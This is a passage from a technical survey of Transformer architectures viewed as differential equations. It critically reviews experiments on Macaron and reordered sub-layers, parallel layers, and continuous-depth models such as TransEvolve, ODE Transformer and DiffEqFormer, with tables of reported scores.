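| Álvarez-López and colleagues | $V=\pm I$, infinitely many tokens | Feed-forward layer with symmetric weights | Sphere | Have isolated points as stationary states |
| Isobe and colleagues | $Q^\top K=V$, symmetric and shared | Trained feed-forward layer | Sphere, with noise | Cluster, then can spread at the end |

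Most of these theorems assume the same attention matrices at every depth. Few language models are built this way, but ALBERT reuses one layer's weights throughout, and Rigollet points to clustering in it. When each layer has its own matrices, one layer may separate tokens that the previous one brought together, and an eigenvector of one layer's value matrix has no special role in the next layer.

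The theorems also don't apply to real models that use several heads. Yi notes that a single head's value map has rank at most the head's dimension. In the original Transformer, the head dimension is 64 and the map acts on 512 dimensions, so at least 448 of its eigenvalues are zero. No single head could therefore meet the two-cluster conjecture's condition of distinct positive eigenvalues, and only all the heads combined could come close to it.

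## Experiments that change the order of attention and feed-forward layers

In experiments on complete Transformers, Lu and colleagues replaced every standard layer with a Macaron layer, which puts a narrow feed-forward sub-layer on each side of attention, and kept the total number of parameters the same.

### The Macaron results

They tested translation on IWSLT14 German–English, which has about 153,000 sentence pairs for training, and WMT14 English–German, which has 4.5 million. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. For language understanding, they trained a 12-layer model as BERT is trained, by filling in masked words, and then fine-tuned it on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

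| Test | Standard Transformer | Macaron | Another entry in the same tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT14, small model | 34.4 | 35.4 | 35.2 (convolutions in place of attention) |
| WMT14, base model | 27.3 | 28.9 | 28.9 (Universal Transformer, which reuses one layer) |
| WMT14, big model | 28.4 | 30.2 | 29.3 (standard Transformer, better training) |
| GLUE average | 77.4 | 79.7 | 78.3 (the original BERT) |

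The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The WMT14 scores of 27.3 and 28.4 come from the 2017 Transformer paper. For the big Macaron model, Lu and colleagues used a larger batch size and learning rate, as Myle Ott and colleagues had recommended in 2018. Ott's team had reached 29.3 with the standard architecture, so the gain over a baseline with similar training is 0.9 points rather than 1.8. The remaining gain is probably not due to chance. In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) trained a big standard model on the same data with five random seeds, and its score varied by only about 0.15.

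The GLUE comparison is fairer in one respect, because Lu and colleagues trained their own BERT on the same text as the Macaron model. Macaron did better on all eight tasks, but three of them (grammatical acceptability, sentence similarity and entailment) account for about three quarters of the total gain. On sentence similarity, Macaron scored 87.5 and their BERT scored 81.2, but the original BERT scored 87.1, so most of the gain on that task reflects a weak baseline.

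### The missing control

A six-layer standard encoder has 12 sub-layers, and its Macaron counterpart has 18. Press and colleagues point out that this 50% increase in depth increases the model's running time by a similar amount. Each token also passes through twice as many feed-forward networks in sequence, so the gain could come from the extra nonlinear depth rather than from a smaller splitting error. Lu and colleagues themselves remark that "stacking more FFN sub-layers" improves results when the numbers of parameters and attention sub-layers are fixed.

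A suitable control would put both narrow feed-forward sub-layers after attention. Write $s$ for attention and $f$ for a narrow feed-forward sub-layer. Three layers of each kind are then

$$\text{Macaron:}\quad f\,s\,f\;\;f\,s\,f\;\;f\,s\,f\qquad\qquad\text{Control:}\quad s\,f\,f\;\;s\,f\,f\;\;s\,f\,f$$

Moving the first $f$ of the Macaron stack to the end produces a control with the same depth and number of parameters. Macaron should beat this control if its gain came from a smaller splitting error, and score about the same if the gain came from extra depth. Lu and colleagues do not report this control, and none of the later tests described below is exactly this comparison.

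Some indirect evidence supports the depth explanation. *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2025, not the rank-collapse paper by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas with the same main title) gave each feed-forward sub-layer three linear layers instead of two and used fewer blocks. These models kept attention and feed-forward in the usual order and reached a lower loss in less training time. Narrowness alone does not seem to help. In *Multi-branch Attentive Transformer* (2020), splitting a feed-forward sub-layer into narrower parallel ones lowered translation quality on IWSLT14 at a fixed number of parameters.

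But extra feed-forward depth isn't always valuable. *FFN Fusion* (2025) starts from large models in which some layers have had their attention removed, leaving several consecutive feed-forward sub-layers. It merges these into one wide sub-layer by concatenating their weights. This works because, in some trained models, consecutive feed-forward sub-layers hardly depend on one another's output. Running whole blocks in parallel proved harder.

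### Half-step pairs in speech recognition

The Macaron layer is best known for its use in speech recognition. In *Conformer*, Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020) placed attention and a convolution, which mixes information from nearby moments, between two half-step feed-forward sub-layers. They trained the model on 970 hours of speech from the LibriSpeech collection and then changed one feature at a time. The table gives the percentage of words the model got wrong on LibriSpeech's "clean" recordings and on its harder "other" recordings.

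| Version | Dev clean | Dev other | Test clean | Test other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer | 1.9 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| One feed-forward sub-layer in place of the pair | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Pair with full steps in place of half steps | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Different activation function (ReLU) | 1.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The advantage of the pair of feed-forward layers, which Gulati and colleagues call significant, is 0.1 or 0.2 points on the harder recordings and zero on the clean ones. Changing the activation function had an effect of similar size. The full-step version, which drops the factor of ½, can compute the same functions, because the output weights can absorb the factor. Dropping it still did as much harm as removing the pair, so that harm must come from the way the network trains, or from chance.

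In another series, Gulati and colleagues removed features one after another while keeping the number of parameters constant. With the convolution already gone, replacing the pair of feed-forward sub-layers with a single one raised the error from 4.8% to 5.1% on one harder set and from 4.9% to 5.0% on the other. *E-Branchformer* (2022) makes a similar comparison in another speech model, with 17 blocks and nearly the same size in both versions. The narrow pair lowered the error on all four sets, by 0.01 to 0.08 points. The effect was larger in *MFA-Conformer* (2022), a model that verifies who is speaking, where removing the pair raised the error rate from 0.64% to 0.84%. However, it is unclear from the comparison whether the single sub-layer received the parameters of the missing one.

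All of these tests compare two feed-forward sub-layers with one, so they have the same confound as the original experiments. *Squeezeformer* (2022) comes closest to controlling for it. It changes the order of the Conformer block from feed-forward, attention, convolution, feed-forward to attention, feed-forward, convolution, feed-forward. Both blocks have two feed-forward sub-layers, but only the Conformer block has one at each end. With the same amount of computation, the new order reduced the error on the harder test set from 7.28% to 7.12%. This test therefore shows no advantage for the Macaron order when the number of feed-forward sub-layers is equal. The result is not decisive, because the new order also separates attention from convolution, which was the main reason for the change.

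### Shuffled sub-layers in language models

Press and colleagues varied the order much more freely. Their baseline was a 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. The baseline averaged 18.65 ± 0.24 over five training runs. They also trained 20 models with the same 16 attention and 16 feed-forward sub-layers in random order. These models did worse on average, but seven matched or beat the baseline's average, and the best reached 18.19.

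The better models tended to have more attention sub-layers in the first half and more feed-forward sub-layers in the second. This led Press and colleagues to try a "sandwich" order of six attention sub-layers, then ten ordinary alternating pairs, then six feed-forward sub-layers. Its perplexity averaged 17.98 over five runs, clearly better than the baseline. On a collection of books, it lowered perplexity from 11.89 to 10.83. Press and colleagues had no explanation for the gain.

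Splitting theory does not supply one either. Suppose that $F$ and $G$ stay the same at every depth. The part of the leading error that depends on the order is then proportional to a simple count. Take every possible pair of one attention and one feed-forward sub-layer, and subtract the number of pairs with feed-forward first from the number with attention first:

| Order of 32 sub-layers | Attention first | Feed-forward first | Difference | Perplexity |
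|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating (standard) | 136 | 120 | 16 | 18.65 |
| Sandwich | 211 | 45 | 166 | 17.98 |
| All attention, then all feed-forward | 256 | 0 | 256 | 18.82 |

The sandwich has about ten times the splitting error of the standard order and the lowest perplexity. The most extreme order has 16 times the error, yet its perplexity is within the baseline's normal variation. In a trained network $F$ and $G$ change with depth, so the counts are only a rough guide. Reordering also changes the functions. Press and colleagues found that attention patterns differed more between a sandwich and a baseline than between two models of the same design. But if splitting error were an important limit on performance, differences this large should be visible in the perplexity.

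The order of sub-layers hardly mattered in translation. Press and colleagues rearranged the encoder or the decoder of the big WMT14 model in ten ways, and the scores all fell between 28.45 and 28.81, compared with 28.74 for the standard order. Even a decoder with all its feed-forward sub-layers at the end did as well as the baseline. It would be surprising if moving one narrow feed-forward sub-layer from the end of a stack to the beginning improved the same kind of model by 0.9 points.

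Unlike Macaron, none of those ten models begins with a feed-forward sub-layer, but ten of the 20 random language models do. Their average perplexity is 19.5, compared with 18.9 for the ten that begin with attention. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but it provides no evidence that starting with a feed-forward step helps. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found that concentrating the feed-forward sub-layers in the middle 70% of layers tends to work better than distributing them evenly, and that those in the first and last few layers may be redundant. The Strang–Marchuk and Lie–Trotter schemes differ at the ends of the stack. Extra depth is therefore the more likely explanation for most of Macaron's gain, although confirming this would require the missing control.

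### Running both sub-layers in parallel

*Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) also describes parallel layers, which give both sub-layers the same input, as Euler's method without splitting. Model designers, however, chose parallel layers for speed. When a model runs on several processors, each sub-layer normally ends with an exchange of results between them, and a parallel layer needs only one exchange instead of two. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) adopted the design from GPT-J, citing a 15% increase in throughput and similar loss early in training. *BAM! Just Like That* (2024) also credits PaLM's parallel layers with higher throughput and no drop in performance.

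Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did find a drawback in a later comparison, *Ladder-Residual*, for which they trained models of 1.2 and 3.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They also tested their own design, the ladder, in which every sub-layer reads the running sum from before the previous sub-layer added its output.

| Design | Perplexity, 1.2B | Benchmark average, 1.2B | Perplexity, 3.5B | Benchmark average, 3.5B |
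|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.54 | 59.98 | 14.48 | 64.11 |
| Parallel | 18.95 | 58.75 | 14.96 | 63.03 |
| Ladder | 18.42 | 58.92 | 14.90 | 62.91 |

The parallel models are 2% to 3% worse in perplexity and about one point worse on benchmarks. Depth could again be the reason. The longest chain of sub-layers that each use the previous one's output contains one sub-layer per layer in a parallel model, two in a standard model and three in a Macaron model. Performance broadly follows that order. The smaller ladder model is an exception, because its longest chain is no longer than the parallel model's but its perplexity is slightly better than the standard model's.

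These models learned their weights with the altered layer in place. Rewiring a model after training is a more direct test of the particle view, because $F$ and $G$ then stay fixed. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, work out how much the output of a layer should change. For small steps,

$$\text{standard}-\text{parallel}=\gamma^2\,G'F+O(\gamma^3)$$

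$G'F$ is the change in the feed-forward velocity that results when attention moves the tokens. In the earlier example with tokens at 1 and 3, the formula predicts differences of 0.05 and −0.15, and the actual differences are 0.063 and −0.138. The commutator alone does not determine these differences.

Mudarisov and colleagues measured the effect in trained models. For each layer, they calculated how much the feed-forward output changes, relative to its size, when the sub-layer receives the tokens as they were before attention. They then switched layers from standard to parallel without retraining. In GPT-2-large, switching the 18 least sensitive of its 36 layers raised the loss by only 0.02, while switching four of the most sensitive raised it by 0.29. In Mistral-7B, switching eight insensitive layers raised the loss by 0.009, and switching four sensitive ones raised it by 0.71. The small-step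 approximation therefore works well for many layers, but in a few the feed-forward sub-layer depends heavily on attention's update to the tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the ladder design to the upper half of a trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without retraining, its score on a broad test of knowledge (MMLU) fell only from 68.1 to 63.2, but its score on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) fell from 85.0 to 10.5. Slightly outdated inputs may harm a long calculation much more than a single answer because errors accumulate. After retraining on three billion tokens, the scores rose to 67.3 on MMLU and 86.8 on GSM8K. Neither ability therefore required the original wiring, even though the trained weights depended on it.

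### Layer orders in current open models

Llama models still run attention first and the feed-forward layer second, while GPT-J and Pythia run them in parallel, as *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes. Many newer designs vary the type of attention instead. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists several that mix more and less computationally demanding types. For example, Gemma 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash alternate attention to nearby tokens with attention to the whole text. The smallest Qwen3.5 model has six layers of full attention and 18 of linear attention, which approximates full attention with less computation, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). Falcon-H1 instead runs attention alongside Mamba, a recurrent mechanism that carries a running summary from token to token, and combines their outputs in every block.

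In Lu's terms, these mechanisms all belong to the interaction term $F$, because they pass information between tokens. Falcon-H1 adds two interaction terms together without splitting them, and Qwen3.5 changes the form of $F$ from layer to layer. Little suggests that numerical analysis guided these choices. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) observes that leading laboratories almost never explain their layouts, except to say that they found the ratio of layer types by experiment. The popularity of a layer order is therefore weak evidence for or against the particle view.

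### What a gain in accuracy can show

A performance gain can show that the particle view is a useful source of designs. The view led Lu and colleagues to a layer that speech researchers adopted, which is a real result even if the layer works for reasons other than the analogy with particles. Differences in performance between orders also confirm that the two sub-layers do not commute, as expected from their nonlinearity.

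Accuracy is weak evidence of whether a network solves a differential equation, and *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) shows that it can also reveal little about the parts of that equation. Deleting all the feed-forward sub-layers raised the loss by 0.47 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 1.6. When the freed parameters were used for more attention layers, the deficit shrank to about 0.006 nats in two of three pairs of training runs. In the third pair, the attention-only model had the lower loss, but the feed-forward model had become unstable during training. At equal computation, the feed-forward models' loss was 0.26 nats lower, but they had 1.8 times as many parameters.

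An attention-only model has no separate convection term, so it lacks the separation between diffusion and convection that Lu and colleagues describe. If models with and without that separation can reach nearly the same loss, then the loss doesn't measure how accurately a model combines diffusion and convection.

A direct test of the numerical explanation would measure the truncation error by solving a trained network's differential equation with very small steps and comparing the result with the output of the actual layers. The explanation would gain support if Macaron models had smaller errors than the control and if models with smaller errors consistently performed better. Lu and colleagues report test scores but not truncation errors. For an ordinary Transformer, the comparison is also ambiguous because the weights do not determine the equation between layers.

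## Models built so that their layers follow a continuous rule in depth

The weights of an ordinary Transformer determine a velocity only at the depths where it has layers. Some designers instead have the model learn its weights as a single function of depth. The differential equation is then defined at every depth, and the number of layers is just the number of steps used to solve it numerically.

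### The same weights at every depth

The simplest continuous rule keeps the weights the same at every depth. *A Neural ODE Interpretation of Transformer Layers* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained small image classifiers with 12 parallel layers on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and made more and more of the layers share weights.

| Different sets of weights among 12 layers | Parameters | Accuracy |
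|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.5 million | 70.92% |
| 6 | 2.9 million | 67.42% |
| 4 | 2.0 million | 66.40% |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 63.68% |
| 2 | 1.1 million | 61.05% |
| 1 | 0.7 million | 53.33% |

The model with a single set of weights also has only an eighth of the parameters, so the table does not separate the effect of constant weights from the effect of a smaller model. Tong and colleagues found that sharing weights also made a language model much worse, raising the perplexity of a 12-layer model on WikiText-103 from 22.87 to 36.27. Most of the clustering theorems assume constant weights, so they describe models that, at this size, predict text much worse than ordinary ones.

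### Attention scores computed once

TransEvolve, which Dutta and colleagues introduced in *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems*, lets attention change with depth without computing it afresh. A standard layer compares every token's query with every token's key, which takes a million dot products for a thousand tokens. TransEvolve does this once, with the tokens' starting vectors. To get the scores for layer $l$, Dutta and colleagues imagine each starting vector extended by a second vector that encodes the depth. Multiplying out the dot product of an extended query and an extended key gives four terms:

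$$s_{ij}(l)=a_{ij}+b_i(l)+c_j(l)+e(l)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the original score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and it never changes. The terms $b_i$ and $c_j$ each combine one token with the depth, and $e$ depends on depth alone. Updating these last three terms takes little computation.

Only $c_j(l)$ can change the attention weights from layer to layer, because $b_i(l)$ and $e(l)$ add the same amount to all of token $i$'s scores, and softmax ignores such a shift. Since $c_j(l)$ raises or lowers token $j$'s score for every token at once, a later layer cannot, within a head, make one token attend more to $j$ and another less. In every layer, the scores depend on the tokens' initial vectors, whereas in Lu and colleagues' equation they depend on the current ones.

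The design also does not force neighbouring layers to be alike. The depth vector consists of sines and cosines of the layer number, but each layer multiplies each of them by its own learned number. TransEvolve therefore tests the reuse of attention scores more than it tests smoothness in depth.

Dutta and colleagues tried both the ordinary feed-forward sub-layer and a version that replaces each weight matrix with a random, approximate rotation, a learned stretch along each axis and another random rotation. The second version has very few parameters to train. They also tried computing new attention scores either once for all six layers of a stack or once every three layers.

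| Model | Fresh scores | Parameters (translation) | English–German | English–French | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Every layer | 65 million | 27.3 | 38.1 | 36.4% |
| TransEvolve, ordinary feed-forward | Every 3 layers | 59 million | 27.2 | 39.5 | 37.8% |
| TransEvolve, ordinary feed-forward | Once | 53 million | 25.8 | 38.0 | 42.2% |
| TransEvolve, random feed-forward | Every 3 layers | 33 million | 23.8 | 33.4 | 39.1% |
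| TransEvolve, random feed-forward | Once | 27 million | 23.1 | 32.6 | 43.2% |

TransEvolve's best English–French score beats the Transformer's by 1.4 BLEU with 10% fewer parameters. But the Transformer's scores come from the 2017 paper, a weak baseline that also inflated the Macaron results. An ordinary Transformer of similar size, trained by another group in 2022, reached 41.05 on this test, although the two setups differ in other ways. The comparisons within TransEvolve are more informative. Recomputing the attention scores halfway up the stack gains about 1.5 BLEU when the feed-forward layers are ordinary, which suggests that scores based on the starting vectors go out of date as the tokens move. Random feed-forward layers lower BLEU by 2.7 to 6.1, so translation needs a well-trained single-particle term.

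### Does interaction dominate in ListOps?

Both patterns reverse on ListOps, a test in which the model reads a nested expression of 500 to 2,000 symbols, made of digits and operations such as taking a maximum, and must give its single-digit result. The version with the least freedom does best, at 43.2%. Dutta and colleagues conclude that diffusion is "more dominant" than convection in the differential equation underlying this task, and that the error introduced by evolving attention from its initial values stays small.

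The results do not support this well. Replacing ordinary feed-forward layers with random ones changes accuracy by about one point, and each figure has an error margin of 0.8. Random feed-forward layers also still move every token by a nonlinear function, so the experiment reduces the training of convection but does not remove convection itself. Attention has a larger effect. Models that compute their attention scores only once are over four points more accurate than models that recompute them halfway. If the interaction between tokens were the decisive part of the task, a more faithful version of it should improve accuracy. Fewer trainable parameters may simply have reduced overfitting. Accuracy also does not directly measure the approximation error, which would require comparing the evolved scores with freshly computed ones. Dutta and colleagues took the baseline Transformer's 36.4% from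 another paper.

### Solvers that choose their own steps

When a model defines a velocity at every depth, a standard solver can adjust the number of steps for each input. Baier-Reinio and De Sterck (2020), in *N-ODE Transformer*, hoped that harder inputs would receive more computation. They tested this on parity, the task of determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a model must use every bit, and theory predicts that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers will struggle as the string grows.

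In each block of the model, attention passes its output directly to a feed-forward network, whose output is the velocity. The weights stay the same throughout a block, except that the network's offsets change in proportion to time. The solver is an adaptive fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which shortens its steps wherever it estimates a large error.

The model did worse than an ordinary Transformer with about the same number of weights. On strings of up to six bits, its best average training accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary model, and training took 2 to 10 times as long. On strings of up to ten bits, where guessing gives about 50%, its accuracy never rose above 61%, while the ordinary model reached 89.7%. A penalty on the length of the tokens' paths raised accuracy for the shortest strings but not for longer ones.

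Baier-Reinio and De Sterck give a convincing explanation. In an ordinary Transformer, each extra layer has new weights, so it can compute something new. An extra solver step reuses its block's weights and only brings the result closer to the path those weights already determine. They add that the solver adapts to its own numerical error, and that nobody has shown that reducing this error makes predictions more accurate. Their models had no layer normalization, and parity is an unusually awkward task, so the result does not rule out gains with other models or tasks.

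### Higher-order steps

A higher-order method computes the velocity several times per step. Li, Du and colleagues (2022), in *ODE Transformer*, built such methods into translation models. Write $H(X)$ for the displacement that a layer gives all the tokens at $X$. Their second-order block takes a trial step, computes the displacement again where the trial step ends, and uses the average:

$$X_{\text{new}}=X+\tfrac12H(X)+\tfrac12H\big(X+H(X)\big)$$

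In the earlier example of a point moving from 1 toward 0, one step of size 0.5 under this rule ends at 0.625, much closer to the true value of 0.607 than the 0.5 given by Euler's method. Unlike the Macaron layer, this block evaluates attention again after the tokens have moved, as a second-order method must.

Li and colleagues applied the method to the encoder. On English–German translation it improved the scores at no cost in parameters, but the encoder had to run each layer's computation two or four times:

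| Method | 6-layer encoder | 24-layer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer | 27.89 | 29.43 |
| Second order | 28.67 | 29.85 |
| Second order, learned weighting | 28.89 | 30.29 |
| Fourth order | 29.03 | 29.80 |

In the deeper encoder, the fourth-order method gains only 0.37 BLEU, down from 1.14, and scores below the second-order method. Li and colleagues attribute such losses to a factor of ½ that each second-order block contributes to the gradient, which would make the gradient vanish in a deep network. But their formula multiplies this ½ by $1+g$, and $g$ is close to 1 whenever a layer's displacement varies only slightly with the tokens' positions. The product is then close to 1, so the ½ does not make the gradient vanish.

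To avoid the supposed problem, they also tried the block without its factors of ½:

$$X_{\text{new}}=X+H(X)+H\big(X+H(X)\big)$$

They still call this a second-order Runge–Kutta method, but it is exactly two Euler steps with the same weights, so the model runs each layer twice. With a six-layer encoder, it scored 28.77, slightly above the 28.67 of the true second-order method. This comparison is the kind of control that the Macaron experiments lack, and it suggests that the second-order model gains from extra computation rather than from a more accurate solution. Zhong and colleagues also saw results on CIFAR-100 improve from 70.92% to 72.66% with a fourth-order solver, but they report no model that repeats its layers the same number of times.

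Li and colleagues also estimated truncation error by training single-layer language models and treating their perplexity as the error. Perplexity fell from 142.33 with an ordinary layer to 126.89 with the fourth-order method. However, perplexity measures prediction, not distance from an exact solution. It was also nearly the same for the block that runs its layer twice (132.67) and the true second-order block (131.80).

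### Weights generated from the layer number

DiffEqFormer, the model in *Neural ODE Transformers*, comes closest to the idea that weights are a function of time. Tong and colleagues feed the depth $t$, along with sines and cosines of it, into a small neural network, and a linear map turns the output into a weight matrix. Every matrix in attention and in the feed-forward layer has its own network and linear map. The model applies attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel.

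Because the last map is linear, each generated matrix is a mixture of a fixed set of learned matrices, and depth changes only the proportions. The best models mix 144 learned matrices. A 24-layer model has only 24 matrices of each type, so the mixture can reproduce practically any list of 24, and the continuous rule does not force neighbouring layers to be similar. Mixing fewer matrices does constrain the layers, but perplexity was worse.

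Training this mixture takes many more parameters. The medium-sized model has 1.86 billion, compared with 345 million for the GPT model of the same shape. After training, a program can compute the weights for each layer once and store them, and the model then runs at the same cost as an ordinary one. Perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was slightly lower in every size:

| Shape of the model | Ordinary | DiffEqFormer |
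|---|---|---|
| GPT-small, 12 layers | 22.60 | 22.06 |
| GPT-medium, 24 layers | 17.85 | 17.67 |
| GPT-large, 36 layers | 15.64 | 15.43 |
| Llama-1B, 16 layers | 10.17 | 9.68 |

The advantage at the GPT-large size depends on one setting of the training algorithm. With the standard value, DiffEqFormer scored 15.89, worse than the ordinary model. Still, these results show that generating weights by a continuous rule need not reduce performance if the rule is flexible enough.

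The rule also supplies weights for depths between the original layers, which an ordinary Transformer lacks. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 18 steps and then fine-tuned it on new text with 9, 12, 18 or 24 steps. When they fine-tuned only small additions to the weights, the versions with 12, 18 and 24 steps had lower perplexity than an ordinary 24-layer GPT model. Fine-tuning can correct errors caused by a new step size, so the experiment does not establish that all four versions follow the same path.

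### Growing eigenvalues and the absence of clusters

When weights vary continuously with depth, one can follow how a head changes through the model. Tong and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of each head's query–key product, which determines the attention scores, and of its value–output product, which determines what the head adds to a token. Both sets of eigenvalues spread out with depth and were largest near the last layers. The value–output products had both positive and negative eigenvalues, so heads pulled tokens together along some directions and pushed them apart along others. In some heads, attraction dominated near the output.

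Tong and colleagues take the larger query–key eigenvalues as a sign of sharper attention, because scores that vary more widely make softmax favour a single token. But larger eigenvalues reliably imply more varied scores only for special matrices, such as symmetric ones. For a general matrix, the singular values determine the variance of the scores. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ has only zero eigenvalues, yet its scores for random vectors have a variance of 100.

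The growth with depth violates the clustering theorems' assumption of constant weights, and Tong and colleagues argue that this growth prevents clusters. They simulated 40 tokens in three dimensions under attention alone, for 200 steps. The query, key and value matrices were random and fixed, apart from a common factor $f(t)$ that multiplied them. With constant $f=\tfrac12$, the tokens formed clusters. With $f=\tfrac12\,t/T$, which grows linearly until the final time $T$, clusters began to form. When the factor grew faster than linearly, the tokens stayed scattered.

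In this simulation, however, the growing weights are also weaker. Every growing factor starts at zero and reaches ½, the constant factor's value, only at the end. Added up over the whole run, the factor amounts to 10 when it is constant, 5 when it grows linearly and 2 when it grows as the fourth power of time. The tokens may have stayed apart because attention was too weak overall to gather them. A fair test would keep this total the same in every run. The theorems also concern unlimited depth, so scattered tokens after 200 steps do not contradict them.

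### Lyapunov exponents for single tokens

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby paths separate. If a small initial gap $\delta(0)$ grows or shrinks as

$$|\delta(t)|\approx e^{\lambda t}\,|\delta(0)|,$$

then $\lambda$ is the exponent. With $\lambda=0.5$, a gap of 0.001 becomes 0.148 after ten units of time. With $\lambda=-0.5$ it shrinks to 0.000007. In a space of many dimensions there is one exponent for each independent direction, and a positive one means that the system magnifies small differences. Strictly, the definition takes the limit of infinite time, so a model with a finite depth has only a finite-time version.

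Tong and colleagues wanted to know which earlier tokens a prediction is most sensitive to. A thousand tokens of 768 numbers each form a state of 768,000 numbers, too many for the usual calculation. They therefore treat each pair of tokens separately. For an input token $i$ and an output token $j$ they solve

$$\frac{dY_{ij}}{dt}=J_{ij}\,Y_{ij},\qquad Y_{ij}(0)=I,$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which the velocity of token $j$ changes as token $i$ moves. This rate includes the attention weight that $j$ gives to $i$, but also the effect of a change in the weights themselves, which a plot of attention weights leaves out.

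When the next word was "its" in an article about the band BIGBANG, the method highlighted the band's name. When the next word was "match" in a report on a five-match Go series, it highlighted "match" in "five-match". Tong and colleagues note that it may have overrated the word "mammalian" in a passage about sleep. These are a few chosen examples, and there is no test of whether changing a highlighted word alters the prediction more than changing another word.

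The equation also leaves out influence that passes through an intermediate token. If token 1 changes token 2 in an early layer and token 2 changes token 3 in a later one, token 3 depends on token 1 even if token 3 never attends to token 1. A complete calculation would sum over all such routes. The values therefore measure direct sensitivity, not the Lyapunov exponents of the whole system.

### Shallow networks as coarse time grids

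Numerical analysts often solve an equation roughly with a few long steps, then refine the answer with many short ones. Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to training in *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*. They split a 12-layer language model into two six-layer networks, one with the odd-numbered layers and one with the even-numbered. They began with 35 rounds spent mainly on the short networks, training each for 100 steps per round and then carrying the changes back to the full model. They then trained only the full model. It reached the same loss as a model trained the standard way, but with 44% less computation.

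How Lauga and colleagues carried the changes back is a small test of the theory. If weights vary smoothly with depth, a trained layer is a good estimate of its neighbour, so its weights can be copied to that neighbour in full. They say that the literature on differential equations supports full copying, but that it would lose too much information in a model with only a dozen layers. They instead moved each neighbour's weights a quarter of the way towards those of the trained layer. An Euler solver with half as many steps would also double the length of each step, and they mention no such doubling. The method may therefore work mainly because networks with fewer layers take less compute and are easier to train. The model was small, with 22 million parameters, and they trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent, which few people use for language models.

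*Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (Jiang, Cyr and colleagues, 2026) runs layers at the same time by dividing them among several processors. Each processor starts from a guess about the hidden states it will receive. A pass over a coarse grid, which takes longer steps through depth, then estimates the errors in these guesses, and the processors correct their results. Repeating this enough times gives the same answer as running the layers in order. Stopping early saves time but biases the gradients, which slows learning as the model approaches its best loss. The program therefore monitors how much each correction still helps, and either adds corrections or returns to ordinary training. With this safeguard, BERT- and GPT-2-style models reached accuracy comparable to standard training.

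### What carries over to ordinary Transformers

*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) shows that as networks get deeper and their steps get smaller, their hidden states approach the solution of a single differential equation, provided their layer weights approach one function of depth. Ordinary Transformers have no such rule. Without it, the proof shows only that each network stays close to an equation built from its own weights, which may differ between networks. Separately trained models of 12 and 36 layers therefore need not approximate the same motion.

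DiffEqFormer's low perplexity shows that a model can follow a continuous rule and predict text well, but not that ordinary models have learned such a rule, since two models can reach the same loss in different ways. When Tong and colleagues plotted the same eigenvalues for ordinary GPT models, they found no clear pattern across layers, so the growing eigenvalues are a property of DiffEqFormer. The pattern may be missing partly because the order of heads in an ordinary model is as arbitrary as that of a feed-forward network's inner units, whereas DiffEqFormer's generators link the heads of successive layers. Li and colleagues, whose own argument requires weights that change slowly with depth, concede that language and translation models learn quite different parameters in different layers, especially near the input.

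One can also convert an ordinary model into a continuous one. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, took two trained Qwen3 models and treated each sub-layer as a velocity. A second-order solver follows this velocity for one unit of time in two steps, evaluating the sub-layer four times instead of once. In terms of the splitting schemes, this makes the sub-steps nearly exact but leaves the splitting error unchanged. After further training on about 20 billion tokens and fine-tuning on eight scientific tasks, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, the smaller converted model gave exactly the right answer in 17.8% of cases on average, compared with 10.1% for the ordinary Qwen3 model.

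Fan and colleagues also trained a control that repeats the original computations without a solver. It started from the same weights, used the same training text and also evaluated each sub-layer four times, and it reached 12.0%. The solver did better than repetition here, unlike in the translation experiment. This may be because it solves the equation accurately. It may also be because the solver still covers only one unit of time, so the tokens end up near where the original sub-layer would have put them, while repeated full steps can move them much further from anything the trained weights are suited to. In either case, the conversion gives every sub-layer its own equation, with time restarting at zero. It makes the path inside a sub-layer more accurate, but does not test whether one layer continues the motion of the layer before.

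## Measurements of hidden states in trained language models

Researchers can follow a single token's hidden state from layer to layer as a trained model processes a text once, or compare the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer as the model writes them. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls these paths vertical and horizontal, respectively. Depth represents time in Lu and colleagues' equation, so only vertical paths can test it. In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) assume that each layer changes a hidden state only slightly, which would justify treating layers as Euler steps. However, they measure continuity by the distance between successive tokens at the final layer, so their 1,080 runs do not test that assumption.

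### When a residual network stays close to its equation

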